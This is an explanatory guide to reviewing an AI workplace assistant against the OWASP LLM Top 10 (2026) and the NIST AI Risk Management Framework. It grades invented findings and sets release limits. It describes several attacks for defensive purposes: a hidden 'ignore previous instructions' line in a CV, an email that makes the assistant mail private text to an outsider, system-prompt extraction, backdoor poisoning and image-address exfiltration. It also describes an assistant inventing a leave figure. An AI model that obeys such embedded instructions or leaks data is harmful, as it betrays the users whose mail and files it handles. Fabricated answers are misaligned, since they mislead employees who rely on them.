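# OWASP and NIST AI risk frameworks in the security review of an AI assistant: severity, finding status and the release gate on open critical findings

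## What does a security review of an AI assistant produce?

A security review of an AI assistant produces a set of findings and a decision, based on them, about whether to release the assistant or a new version of it. An organisation carries out the review before release, and the reviewers look for ways the assistant could do harm, either when someone attacks it or when it fails without an attacker. Each finding records a weakness in that particular system, with evidence, an owner, a severity (a grade for how bad the consequences would be) and a status (where the finding stands between discovery and verified closure). The organisation may tie the decision to a release gate, which is a rule that a version must satisfy before release, such as having no open findings of the highest severity.

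Two public documents can guide the review, and both are voluntary. The Top 10 for LLM Applications lists the most serious security risks in software built on language models. It is a community list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that works to improve software security. The AI Risk Management Framework describes how an organisation should handle the risks of AI. It comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce.

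### The parts of an assistant

A hypothetical workplace assistant reads a user's mail and files, searches the web and can send mail. It is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ordinary software around the model opens files and sends mail, which the model cannot do by itself. That software also assembles the model's context, the text it works from.

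The context includes the system prompt, which holds the developer's hidden instructions on the assistant's purpose, its tone and what it should refuse. The user's request comes next, along with any documents that a search has pulled from the mailbox, the files or the web, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The context may also include memory, which consists of notes the software saved from earlier conversations. It also contains descriptions of the tools, which are functions the model can call by producing text in a set form.

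Suppose the user asks the invented assistant when a supplier will deliver. The model first outputs a request to search the mailbox. The software runs the search and adds the messages to the context, and the model then outputs either another request or an answer. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning similarly describes an agent as a system that acts on a model's output and adds the results to the model's context.

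Each tool runs under an account, and that account's permissions determine what the tool can reach. A system prompt instruction such as "only read this user's mail" changes what the model is likely to request, but the account's permissions stay the same.

### Why one stream of text is a problem

The model receives everything in its context as a single sequence of tokens. The developer wrote the system prompt and a stranger may have written an email in the same context, but nothing in the sequence enforces the difference. NIST attributes many security vulnerabilities in LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

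Older technology had the same problem. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field such as a web page's search box and the database runs them. The remedy is the parameterised query, which marks the user's input as a value so that the database engine can never treat it as a command.

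Schneier and NIST both treat the weakness of language models as the same sort of flaw as SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same sort of cure. A database engine handles commands and values as different things, so a fix can keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token, and training it to prioritize instructions or marking which passages are data doesn't give it a built-in distinction between the two. The post doesn't deny that the flaws have the same form, but the cure is what matters to a reviewer, who should not expect a patch that closes the weakness for good.

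### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model act against its developer's intent. In a harmless example from David C, a recruiter's system gives a model each candidate's CV and instructs it to score whether the CV meets the requirements. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model approves the CV because of that text, it has treated data as an instruction.

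That is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate never used the recruiter's system and only wrote something that the system later took in. If the recruiter had typed the same line into the system, the injection would have been direct. NIST separates the two by who mounts the attack. The main user mounts a direct attack, while a third party mounts an indirect one, often harming the main user. The difference matters for a workplace assistant because its users are employees, whom the company knows and can hold to account, but anyone in the world can send them an email.

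OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the previous edition of the list, notes that the text can be invisible to a person as long as the model parses it. The person behind it may also mean no harm, since the definition in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) includes input from legitimate users. According to a summary by Respan (2026), a company that sells attack testing for AI agents, the 2026 edition counts tool output, images, audio tracks and stored memory among the routes in. Memory is the worst of these for a reviewer, because an instruction that gets into the saved notes comes back in later sessions, long after the document that carried it has gone.

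### Weakness, finding, risk, control

A review quickly goes wrong if it confuses a weakness with a finding. A weakness is a property of a system that can lead to harm. For example, the model in a CV screener may follow instructions written in a CV, and every screener built the same way has this weakness. A finding is a written record that someone has demonstrated the weakness in one particular system. In this example, the evidence would be the version of the screener tested, the CV used and the resulting approval.

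Risk combines the harm an event would do with how likely it is, so the same weakness can carry very different risks. The hidden line has little effect if a recruiter reads every CV anyway, but a much greater effect if the screener sends out invitations on its own.

A control is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less damaging. Controls against prompt injection can try to keep hostile text from having an effect, with filters or markers around outside content, and can limit what happens when it does. David C emphasizes limiting the effect, particularly through safeguards in ordinary code that constrain the system's actions whatever the model produces. He borrows a rule from an online discussion that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. A company would not give a random outsider access to its privileged tools, so a model processing mail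 from random outsiders should not have that access either.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 edition advises developers to design the surrounding system assuming that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail. NIST describes the same approach, in which developers assume that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it. In the press release for the new edition (OWASP, 2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, says he wants enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

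Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. According to David C, this risk is never zero for prompt injection, so a system that cannot tolerate it may not be a good use for a language model.

### The steps of a review

A review moves through eight steps: scope, threat model, test, record, grade, fix, retest, decide.

The scope specifies which version of the assistant the reviewers will examine, which tools and data will be attached to it, and what they will leave out. Respan advises going through OWASP's ten categories and naming the product feature that makes each one reachable. Anyone who can converse with the assistant can test some categories, but others require knowledge of how the developers built it, and a tester without that knowledge should report them as untested. Respan sells testing, but the advice is sound whoever does the testing, because readers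 can easily mistake a blank result for a pass.

A threat model then sets out who might attack, what they can access and what they would want. NIST sorts attackers by capability. Some can send queries to the system, some control a resource that it will read, and some can alter the training data or the model itself. Every employee can query the invented assistant, and everyone with an email account can control something it will read. NIST also lists attackers' goals, which are to disrupt a service, make it produce what they want, get private information, or get around restrictions on its use.

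Testers try the attacks by hand or with another model that generates and refines them. OWASP's *Resources Library* lists an eight-phase testing method, including planning, mapping the attack surface, exploitation and impact assessment. NIST warns that tests may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find. It also warns that tests measure a system at one moment, so a new attack or a more capable model can overturn the result.

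When a test attack succeeds, the reviewers record and grade a finding, its owner arranges a fix, and a tester then retests it. If a developer responds to the CV example with a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions", a tester who repeats the original attack word for word will see it fail and may close the finding. David C warns about such filters because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. A useful retest therefore repeats the original attack and also varies its wording and route. The person with authority over the release can decide whether it goes ahead only after such a retest.

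### What a finding record holds

The record of a finding has to let someone who did not take part in the review repeat the test, judge the harm and know whom to ask. F1, the first finding on the invented assistant, shows the fields. An outsider sends an employee an email containing a hidden instruction. When the employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the software puts the email into the context, and the model's output includes a call to the mail tool that sends private text from the inbox to an outside address.

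| Field | Entry for F1 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Identifier and title | F1: a hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant send private text outside |
| System and version | Workplace assistant, first release candidate, mail tool switched on |
| Conditions | The attacker can email the user; the user asks for a summary of the inbox |
| Evidence | The email, the full context, and the log of the mail tool's call; private text went out in 6 of 20 attempts |
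| Harm | Confidential text reaches an outsider, and the user sees only a normal summary |
| Category | Prompt Injection, OWASP list, 2026 edition |
| Severity | Blank until the grading step |
| Owner | The lead engineer for the mail tool |
| Proposed fix | The mail tool sends nothing to an outside address until the user confirms it |
| Status | Reported, no fix yet |
| Retest | Blank until there is a fix |

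Reviewers can easily skimp on two of these entries, the evidence and the category. The evidence should include both the input that caused the damage and the recorded action, because the owner can't tell what to repair from a bare statement that the assistant "leaked data". The category needs the year of the list because OWASP renumbers its categories between editions. According to Respan, LLM06 was Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and is Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition.

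### The other five findings

F2 is that the invented assistant's mail tool needs access to one user's mailbox, but its account can read and send from every mailbox in the company. The reviewers found this by checking the account's settings, and there was no attack to demonstrate. OWASP lists excessive permissions among the causes of what it calls excessive agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine. F2 also affects the impact of F1. David C says reviewers should measure an injection's impact by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools, which F2 extends to every mailbox in the company.

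F3 concerns the system prompt. A user can get the invented assistant to recite its hidden instructions, which contain guidance on tone and date formats but no secrets. Such leaks are common. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries, such as a request to repeat every sentence of the conversation, extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain pairs of models and datasets. Respan summarizes OWASP's long-held position as being that developers should never treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. On that view, the developers of the invented assistant got the important part right by leaving secrets out of the prompt, and F3 serves as a record that somebody checked.

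F4 is that nothing caps the cost of a runaway task. If a web search finds nothing useful, the assistant can keep searching all night while the company pays for every token. NIST describes short injected prompts that start long-running or looping work, so an attacker could cause this on purpose. A badly worded request from an employee might also cause it. Limiting the number of requests would only partly help, because a few very expensive requests can stay within the limit. Respan recommends adding a hard spending cap.

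Finding F5 can occur without an attacker. Asked how many days of leave an employee can carry into the next year, the fictional assistant confidently gives a figure that appears in no company document. OWASP counts misinformation among its ten risks, so F5 belongs in the security review even though it may look like a quality defect for the product team. Infosecurity Magazine's test is whether the false output is credible enough to influence a human decision or an automated action. The leave figure meets that test if an employee relies on it to book a holiday. OWASP recommends tying answers to authoritative, current sources, which should make invented answers rarer but probably won't eliminate them.

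F6 is the most ordinary finding in the set. The invented assistant includes a software library, a package of code that somebody else wrote, and the library has a published flaw. AI systems are software, as NIST observes, and like other software they depend on third-party code. Attackers can read about the flaw as easily as the developers can. The reviewers still have to work out whether the assistant ever runs the faulty part of the library. If the library's maintainers have issued a corrected version, installing it removes the weakness entirely, whereas no such fix exists for F1.

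## What do the OWASP categories cover, and what does their ranking mean?

The six findings on the invented assistant fall into six different categories of OWASP's list, leaving four without a finding. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August 2026. It has 122 pages, up from 46 in the 2025 edition, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security-testing company Citadelo.

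| Place in 2026 | Category | Place in 2025 | Finding (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | F1, hidden instruction in an email |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | None |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | F2, access to every mailbox |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | F6, library with a published flaw |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | None |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | F4, no cap on a runaway task |
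| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | F5, made-up leave figure |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | F3, recited system prompt |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | None |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | None |

Reviewers should copy category numbers from OWASP's own document, because summaries contain errors. An article by ReversingLabs, a software security company, swaps the misinformation and unbounded consumption categories, while SC Media and Citadelo list them in the order shown here.

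### What each category covers

F1 is a typical case of Prompt Injection. Steve Wilson of OWASP told ReversingLabs that three years ago the problem seemed as avoidable as SQL injection. He now considers it unavoidable, because attackers improve their techniques faster than models learn to detect them. The main control is therefore still to limit what the model can do. Citadelo adds that developers should keep their input filters but give them a lower priority.

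Sensitive Information Disclosure means that confidential, regulated or proprietary data reaches a channel that nobody authorised. Infosecurity Magazine describes a typical case in which users accidentally enter personal data or passwords and the model later reveals them to somebody else. The channels include the assistant's answers and, according to Respan, logs, the text a model produces while reasoning, and the arguments of tool calls, which are the details the model fills in when it calls a tool. Timing is another channel, because an unusually fast answer may reveal to an outsider that the software had stored it after someone else asked the same question. The main control is to apply the same classification and redaction rules to every channel. F1 also involves this category, because the private text leaves in the arguments of a call to the mail tool. Its record names Prompt Injection,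 which is how the attack begins, and could add Sensitive Information Disclosure as the result.

Excessive Agency is a weakness that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to a damaging action, whatever caused that output. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists the root causes as excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, and Citadelo reports the same three for 2026. A mail summariser that only needs to read mail has excessive functionality if its tool can also send it. It has excessive permissions if the tool can send as any employee, not just the person using it, and excessive autonomy if it sends without asking that person to confirm. F2 is a case of excessive permissions. The confirmation step proposed as a fix for F1 would reduce the assistant's autonomy but not the account's access, so F2 would remain.

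The main control is to give the assistant fewer tools with narrower functions, and to run each tool with the permissions of the user who made the request. OWASP also suggests limiting how fast the mail tool can send, which wouldn't prevent a theft but would reduce how much is taken. Respan describes another check, written in ordinary code, that examines each privileged call and its arguments just before the call runs.

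Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees that developers should restrict agency. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restrictions would make it less capable and less secure. His argument is mainly about autonomy and has little bearing on F2, because an assistant that handles one person's mail would not get better at repairing security gaps if it had access to everyone else's.

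The Supply Chain category covers what the developers took from others. For a language model, this includes training data, the base model and adapters, which are small add-on files that change how a model behaves. The 2026 entry adds model files that differ from their description. A published account of a model's origin doesn't guarantee anything about the file, so the main control is to check the file itself. One such check uses a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they are altered. F6 also fits this category, but a hash would not help with it because the flaw is part of the genuine library.

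Data and Model Poisoning covers tampering with the data that a model learns from or retrieves, or with the training itself. Tampering may create a backdoor, which leaves the model's behaviour normal until a particular trigger appears in the input. Routine tests then pass because the testers don't know the trigger. Controls therefore have to start earlier, by checking where the data came from and who could change it. Testers who only converse with the invented assistant can't rule out poisoning because, as Respan notes, they would need to see the build pipeline.

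F4 falls under Unbounded Consumption, the uncontrolled use of a model's computing power. It includes outages, runaway bills and the cloning of a model through its responses to queries. An attacker can trigger very expensive computation while spending almost nothing. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations as an agent reasons, calls outside services and retries failed steps. He recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, and circuit breakers, which halt a task when its consumption looks abnormal. In F4, a limit on searches per task could end the all-night search well before the bill reached a spending cap.

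F5, the made-up leave figure, belongs to Misinformation. It could mislead one employee, but the damage from a credible false answer can also spread through software. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the application security company Invicti, gives an example in which a coding assistant reports a nonexistent flaw and files it as critical, and an engineer may spend three hours looking for it. Citadelo describes a control called claim-check-act, in which the software verifies a claim before anything acts on it. For F5, the software could look for the figure in the company's leave policy and withhold the answer if it found no match.

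Hidden Context Exposure covers the extraction of anything an application puts into the model's context without showing it to the user. This includes the system prompt, tool descriptions and any policy text retrieved by search. F3 belongs in this category. The main control is to treat none of this material as secret.

The Vector and Embedding Weaknesses category covers flaws in the search that picks documents for the model. The search turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. If the search doesn't check who may read each document, an employee who asks the invented assistant about pay could get text from a manager's confidential file. This failure requires no hostile instruction, which is why OWASP separates the category from Prompt Injection.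 Some attackers can also reconstruct text from its embedding. The main control is a permission check in the search, before any passage reaches the model.

Improper Output Handling means that software passes a model's output to another component without checking it. A browser may then run code in the output, or a server may execute it as a command. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry also covers programs that automatically load outside content mentioned in an answer, since attackers can use them to extract data. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the invented assistant include an image address containing private text in its answer. When the user's program loads the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server. The proposed fix for F1 would not stop this because the data doesn't go through the mail tool. The main control is to treat the model's output as untrusted input and clean it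 before another component uses it.

### What changed from the 2025 edition

Only the first two categories kept their places. Unbounded Consumption rose furthest, from tenth to sixth, and Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, whom ReversingLabs also interviewed, links the rise of Excessive Agency to the spread of agents. Most early applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools, but by 2026 agents with memory and access to files had become normal. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary by the security software vendor Mend.io, attributes the rise of Unbounded Consumption to the practitioners' votes. Mend.io says it rose because the costs now show up on invoices.

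Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth, the largest drop on the list, although OWASP widened the entry to include insecure code written by AI assistants. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the categories above it had become more urgent and that output handling had not become safer. The ranking is relative, so a category can fall while its danger stays the same or grows.

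OWASP renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure because an attacker might extract more than the system prompt. For example, if a tester got the invented assistant to reveal its tool descriptions, the result would clearly belong under the new title but would have been hard to file under the old one.

OWASP added no new categories in the 2026 edition. According to Respan, it put new attacks into existing entries because thin new categories would fragment the list without benefit. This makes the 2025 and 2026 editions easy to match, but older findings can take more work. Some of the contents of the 2023 category Insecure Plugin Design have since moved to Excessive Agency and some to Supply Chain, so someone has to reread an old finding in that category before giving it a 2026 number.

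### How OWASP made the ranking

OWASP ranked the categories in earlier editions only by a vote of practitioners. For 2026, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, which are programs that sort each incident by type of risk. They sorted 6,639 incidents, and the other 14% or so had too little detail to sort.

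The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the project's leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a quarter was enough to move a category noticeably where the vote and the data were far apart.

The order depends on the numbers being weighted as well as the weights. Suppose OWASP had taken a weighted average of ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but incident counts alone would have put it outside the top ten, so its score would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure ranked second in both the vote and the data, its score would be 2, which would put it ahead of prompt injection. Prompt injection stayed first, so OWASP probably combined something finer than ranks, such as shares of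 the vote, or used its own judgment at the end. Either way, readers can't infer how common a category's incidents are from its rank.

### Where the vote and the incidents disagree

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Security teams work hard against this attack, so fewer successful cases reach a public database, and the count understates the risk. Invicti accepts this explanation and concludes that low counts mean the defences are working.

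The explanation is plausible, but the incident data can't establish it. The count would also be low if attackers rarely tried prompt injection, or if victims rarely noticed it. In F1, for example, the user sees only a normal summary and has no reason to report anything. Classification could also lower the count, since a record of F1 that mentioned only the leaked text might be classified under Sensitive Information Disclosure.

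To tell these possibilities apart, OWASP would need to know how many attacks the defences stopped, or how often the same attacks succeed against well-defended and poorly defended systems. Public reports of successful attacks contain neither figure, so supporters of any category with a low count could make the same argument. The case for keeping prompt injection first therefore rests on practitioners' judgment and the lack of a complete fix.

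Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. It finished seventh, up from ninth. Invicti interprets the gap as a sign that many teams still judge misinformation by how people used language models in the past, when a wrong answer usually affected only the person reading it. Now a wrong answer can also trigger an action in another system.

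The sources of the data may partly explain the gap. A database of AI harms can include cases where a model was simply wrong, while practitioners voting on a security list may be thinking mainly of attackers. Patel similarly says that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the data measures harm that has happened.

A count of incidents can't support Mend.io's further claim that the incident record shows the most expensive failures involve no attacker, because a thousand cheap mistakes may cost less than one theft. The data still gives a reviewer good reason to take F5 seriously, even though it involved no attack.

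The vote and the data matched on two categories near the top. Citadelo reports that OWASP is most confident in its ranking of Sensitive Information Disclosure, where the two fully match. In OWASP's press release, however, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says they match most clearly on Excessive Agency. Both statements can be true if the vote and the data gave Sensitive Information Disclosure the same rank and both moved Excessive Agency up.

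### Why a category's rank is not a finding's severity

The ranking compares whole categories across all the applications that the voters considered or the incident reports covered. Severity applies to one weakness in one system, so reviewers who base it on the category's rank rely on an average over other people's systems instead of the facts about their own.

Severity can vary widely within one category. Invicti reports that the scale for Hidden Context Exposure runs from informational, meaning worth recording but harmless by itself, to critical. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from the security-training company SecureFlag, rates a leak as informational if the hidden text contains no secrets or security-relevant logic. A leak is critical if either the text contains credentials or the application relies on secrecy to enforce permissions, and an attacker can also use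 the leak to take large amounts of data or gain wider privileges in a connected system.

F3 is at the informational end of the severity scale because the leaked prompt covers only tone and date formats. If the prompt had contained the key to the company's mail service, the leak would be critical, because anyone who extracted the prompt could read mail without going through the assistant. The attacker's method, the OWASP category and the category's place on the list would all be the same.

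SecureFlag also describes a case between these extremes, in which an attacker extracts the names and parameters of an assistant's tools but no passwords. The leak does no direct damage, but the attacker now knows which tools to target in the next prompt injection. Its severity depends on what the tools can do and what controls restrict them, so a reviewer can't grade the leak from the leaked text alone.

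Other categories vary as widely. A prompt injection that only makes the invented assistant answer in rhyme belongs to the first category on the list and harms nobody. Improper Output Handling is last, yet Respan includes remote code execution among its consequences, meaning an attacker can run programs on the company's server. OWASP wrote in 2025 that the impact of Excessive Agency depends on which systems the application can interact with. F2 would be minor if the mail account could reach only empty test mailboxes, but it can reach the whole company's mail.

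The 2026 entry on Sensitive Information Disclosure applies the same principle to leaked text. According to Citadelo, the severity depends on what a recipient could learn, not on whether the text reads like ordinary language. A message saying Thursday's meeting with the buyers is cancelled contains no password or account number, but a competitor could learn from it that a sale has collapsed.

The change of edition is another reason to keep rank and severity separate. Suppose a review in July 2026 had found that the invented assistant's output could run code on a server. The category for that flaw ranked fifth at the time and dropped to tenth on 3 August. Nothing in the assistant changed that day, so the finding was as severe as before. A company that graded findings by rank would have lowered its severity even though the flaw had not been fixed.

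Rank gives a little information about likelihood, which some grading schemes include in severity, because incident counts make up a quarter of the result. But the counts come from many different systems, and for prompt injection they point in the opposite direction from the final rank. Evidence from the system under review is much more informative than first place on a public list. The testers of F1, for example, got private text out of the company's assistant in 6 of 20 attempts.

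The ranking is more useful earlier in a review, when the team decides what to test first and how much time to spend on it. A team with a week for testing could reasonably start with prompt injection and excessive agency. It should still adjust the order to the product, because an assistant that answers questions about medication may need misinformation tests first. OWASP has a separate project for grading individual flaws in agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS).

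### When the Agentic Top 10 applies

OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model used as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems.

To decide which list applies to a product, Mend.io suggests asking whether it can call tools or other systems, whether it carries information from one session to the next, and what it can write to and what depends on the things it writes to. A chatbot that answers questions from a fixed set of company documents, keeps no memory and changes nothing needs only the LLM list. The agentic list applies to the invented assistant because it calls tools, may keep notes from earlier conversations and sends mail that recipients may act on.

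Reviewers should use both lists, although Mend.io describes this as a move from one to the other. Invicti reports that OWASP considers neither list complete on its own, and that the entries on Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption refer readers to the agentic list. On the invented assistant, those references apply to F2 and F4. Both lists also apply to F1, because the attack begins with text the model reads and ends with an action by a tool. F3 and F6 would look much the same in a simple chatbot.

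The reviewers should ask the three questions again whenever a version gains a tool, because the answers can change. In the current version, F5 is a false statement that an employee may or may not believe. If the developers add a tool that books leave, the same false figure could lead to a wrong entry in the company's records before anyone has read it.

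## What does the NIST framework ask for before release?

NIST expects an organisation to decide how much risk it will bear, test the system, compare the remaining risk with that limit and then decide whether to release it. These expectations come from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a general guide for every industry and every kind of AI. The reviewers of the invented assistant use the OWASP list to know what to look for, and the NIST framework is more useful once they have found F1 to F6 and the company has to decide what to do about them. The framework doesn't set a risk limit, so the company has to set its own.

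### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the working part of the framework, has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and makes people responsible for carrying them out. Under Map, it establishes what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for those risks and tracks them, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them.

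Each function contains categories, and each category contains subcategories, each of which briefly describes an outcome the organisation should reach. For example, the category MAP 1 covers understanding the system's context, and its subcategory MAP 1.5 is that the organisation has determined and documented its risk tolerances. The Core has 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

Each subcategory describes a result but doesn't prescribe a method. A company could satisfy MAP 1.5 with a single sentence or a forty-page policy. NIST suggests actions in a companion document, the AI RMF Playbook, but stresses that they are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order. Organisations may also choose only some of the subcategories. A company that claims to follow the AI RMF could therefore mean all 72 subcategories or only five, and a customer should ask which ones.

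Govern applies throughout. NIST expects most organisations to start with Map once Govern is in place, then continue to Measure or Manage, and repeat the work as the system changes. Map should give them enough information for an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. For the invented assistant, this was the time to ask whether it needed to send mail. If it had only drafted messages and left employees to send them, the mail tool could not have sent private text to an outsider as it did in F1.

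Seven subcategories matter most for the later decision to release: MAP 1.5, MEASURE 2.6 and 2.7, and MANAGE 1.1 to 1.4.

### Risk tolerance

The later comparisons depend on MAP 1.5, which covers risk tolerance. NIST defines this as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It doesn't prescribe a tolerance because the acceptable level depends on the use, the law and the organisation's priorities. A hospital and a games company could reasonably set different limits for the same assistant. NIST says organisations should follow existing legal or industry rules. Where there are none, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance", but NIST doesn't explain what would count as reasonable. It also acknowledges that people may not yet know how to specify a tolerance in some contexts, where a risk management framework may not be readily applicable.

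A tolerance such as "we accept only low risks" would not help anyone decide about F1. The engineer responsible for the mail tool might call the risk low because no real attacker has tried the trick, while the company's lawyer might call it intolerable. A usable tolerance should limit both parts of a risk, its likelihood and its harm. The manager who owns the invented assistant could write:

> We will release the assistant if attacks by outsiders extract confidential text in at most 1 in 100 test attempts, no attack can reach beyond the mailbox of the employee using the assistant, and no task can cost more than $50. Only the chief operating officer may approve a release outside these limits.

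F1 exceeds the first limit, because the attack succeeded in 30% of the tests. F2 exceeds the second, because the mail account can reach every mailbox, and F4 exceeds the third, because nothing caps the cost of a task. F3 is within the limits, because the leaked system prompt contains nothing confidential. F6 depends on whether an outsider could use the library's flaw to reach the mail, which the reviewers still have to determine. No limit in the sentence covers F5, the made-up leave figure, so the manager would need to add one, such as a maximum share of wrong answers to questions about pay and leave.

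The manager should also work out how many leaks a limit of 1 in 100 would allow. Suppose an attacker sends the hidden instruction to all 500 employees and each asks for a summary of the morning's mail. At a success rate of 1%, private text from about five employees would leave the company, compared with about 150 at the rate in F1. If the manager could not defend five leaks to the company's customers, the limit is too high.

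It may help to estimate how those five leaks would affect the business. In October 2026, NIST opened a draft guide to technology risk for public comment. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the guide helps organisations express such risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other business risks. For the invented company, the effects might include having to notify the people named in the leaked messages and losing a customer.

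The manager should write down the limit before the review begins. A manager who has promised a release on Monday and already knows that the attack works in 30% of attempts will be tempted to set the limit just above 30%. NIST expects tolerances to change as systems and policies change, so the manager may revise the limit later, but a written record lets others see the change and ask why it was made.

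### Safety and security tests

The wording of MEASURE 2.6, on safety, is stricter than that of MEASURE 2.7, on security and resilience, and the difference matters for a release. Under MEASURE 2.6, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe, that its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance, and that it can fail safely. Under MEASURE 2.7, it only has to evaluate security and resilience and document the results. A company could therefore satisfy the wording of MEASURE 2.7 by recording F1 accurately, even if it did nothing about it.

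MEASURE 2.6 may fill this gap, depending on how broadly it is read. NIST takes its definition of safety from an international standard, under which a system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The leak in F1 endangers none of these in the ordinary sense, unless confidential text counts as property. On a broader reading, the "residual negative risk" in MEASURE 2.6 includes risks of every kind, so the company would have to bring F1 within its tolerance too. The broader reading is better for a company's own rules, because the main danger of an assistant that reads mail is that the mail will leak, and a tolerance that ignored data theft would not cover that.

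Testers can check whether a system fails safely. For F4, they can give the invented assistant a search that has no answer and see whether it stops and reports that it found nothing. MEASURE 2.6 also calls for safety metrics that reflect how quickly the organisation responds to failures. If a search runs all night and nobody looks at the bill until morning, the response time is eight hours or more. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react. An automatic limit on each task is therefore safer than an alert to an engineer who may be asleep.

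Several other subcategories affect how far to trust the test results. Under MEASURE 2.3, testers demonstrate performance in conditions similar to real use, so an empty demonstration mailbox would be a poor place to retest F1. MEASURE 1.3 involves people who were not the system's front-line developers. Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure. For the invented assistant, these would include data poisoning if the testers had no access to the model's training. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

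Risk measurements can also mislead. NIST acknowledges that experts have reached no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and that people can oversimplify measurements or game them. For the invented assistant, a tester could bring the success rate in F1 below 1 in 100 just by choosing clumsier attack emails. The limit therefore means little unless the company also specifies the attacks, or at least who chooses them. NIST leaves the precise thresholds for such metrics to human judgment.

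### Deciding whether to proceed

MANAGE 1.1 is the closest the framework comes to a release decision. Under it, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST writes only that "a determination is made", without specifying who makes it or on what grounds. GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risks, but the company still has to name the person who decides.

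The two questions in MANAGE 1.1 can have different answers. An assistant might resist every attack and still be too inaccurate to be worth releasing, or it might be very useful but too dangerous to release. MANAGE 2.1 adds a comparison with alternatives that don't use AI. For example, employees with questions about leave could be given a link to the company's policy, which would avoid the risk of an AI making up a figure.

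Under MANAGE 1.2, the organisation prioritises its risks by impact, likelihood and the available resources or methods, so a finding's priority can differ from its severity. Installing a corrected library for F6 might take an hour, while changing the mail account's permissions for F2 might take two weeks. The team could sensibly finish F6 first even if F2 is much worse. The longer repair time would be a bad reason to grade F2 lower, because an attacker can use the account's access until the repair is done.

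Under MANAGE 1.3, the organisation plans and documents its responses to high-priority risks. It can mitigate a risk with controls, avoid it by giving up the activity that creates it, transfer part of the cost to somebody else, such as an insurer, or accept the risk and go ahead. The table gives a possible response to each invented finding and the risk that would remain.

| Finding (invented) | Possible response | Risk that would remain |
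|---|---|---|
| F1, hidden instruction in an email | Mitigate: the user confirms each message to an outside address | Users may confirm without reading, or text may leave by another route |
| F2, access to every mailbox | Mitigate: the tool runs with the permissions of the employee using it | An attack can still reach that employee's mail |
| F3, recited system prompt | Accept: the prompt stays as it is | A developer may add a secret to a later version |
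| F4, no cap on a runaway task | Mitigate: the software stops a task that reaches its cost limit | Many tasks below the limit can still add up |
| F5, made-up leave figure | Avoid: the software sends leave questions to the policy page | The assistant may make up answers on other subjects |
| F6, library with a published flaw | Mitigate: the developers install a corrected version | The library may have flaws that nobody has published |

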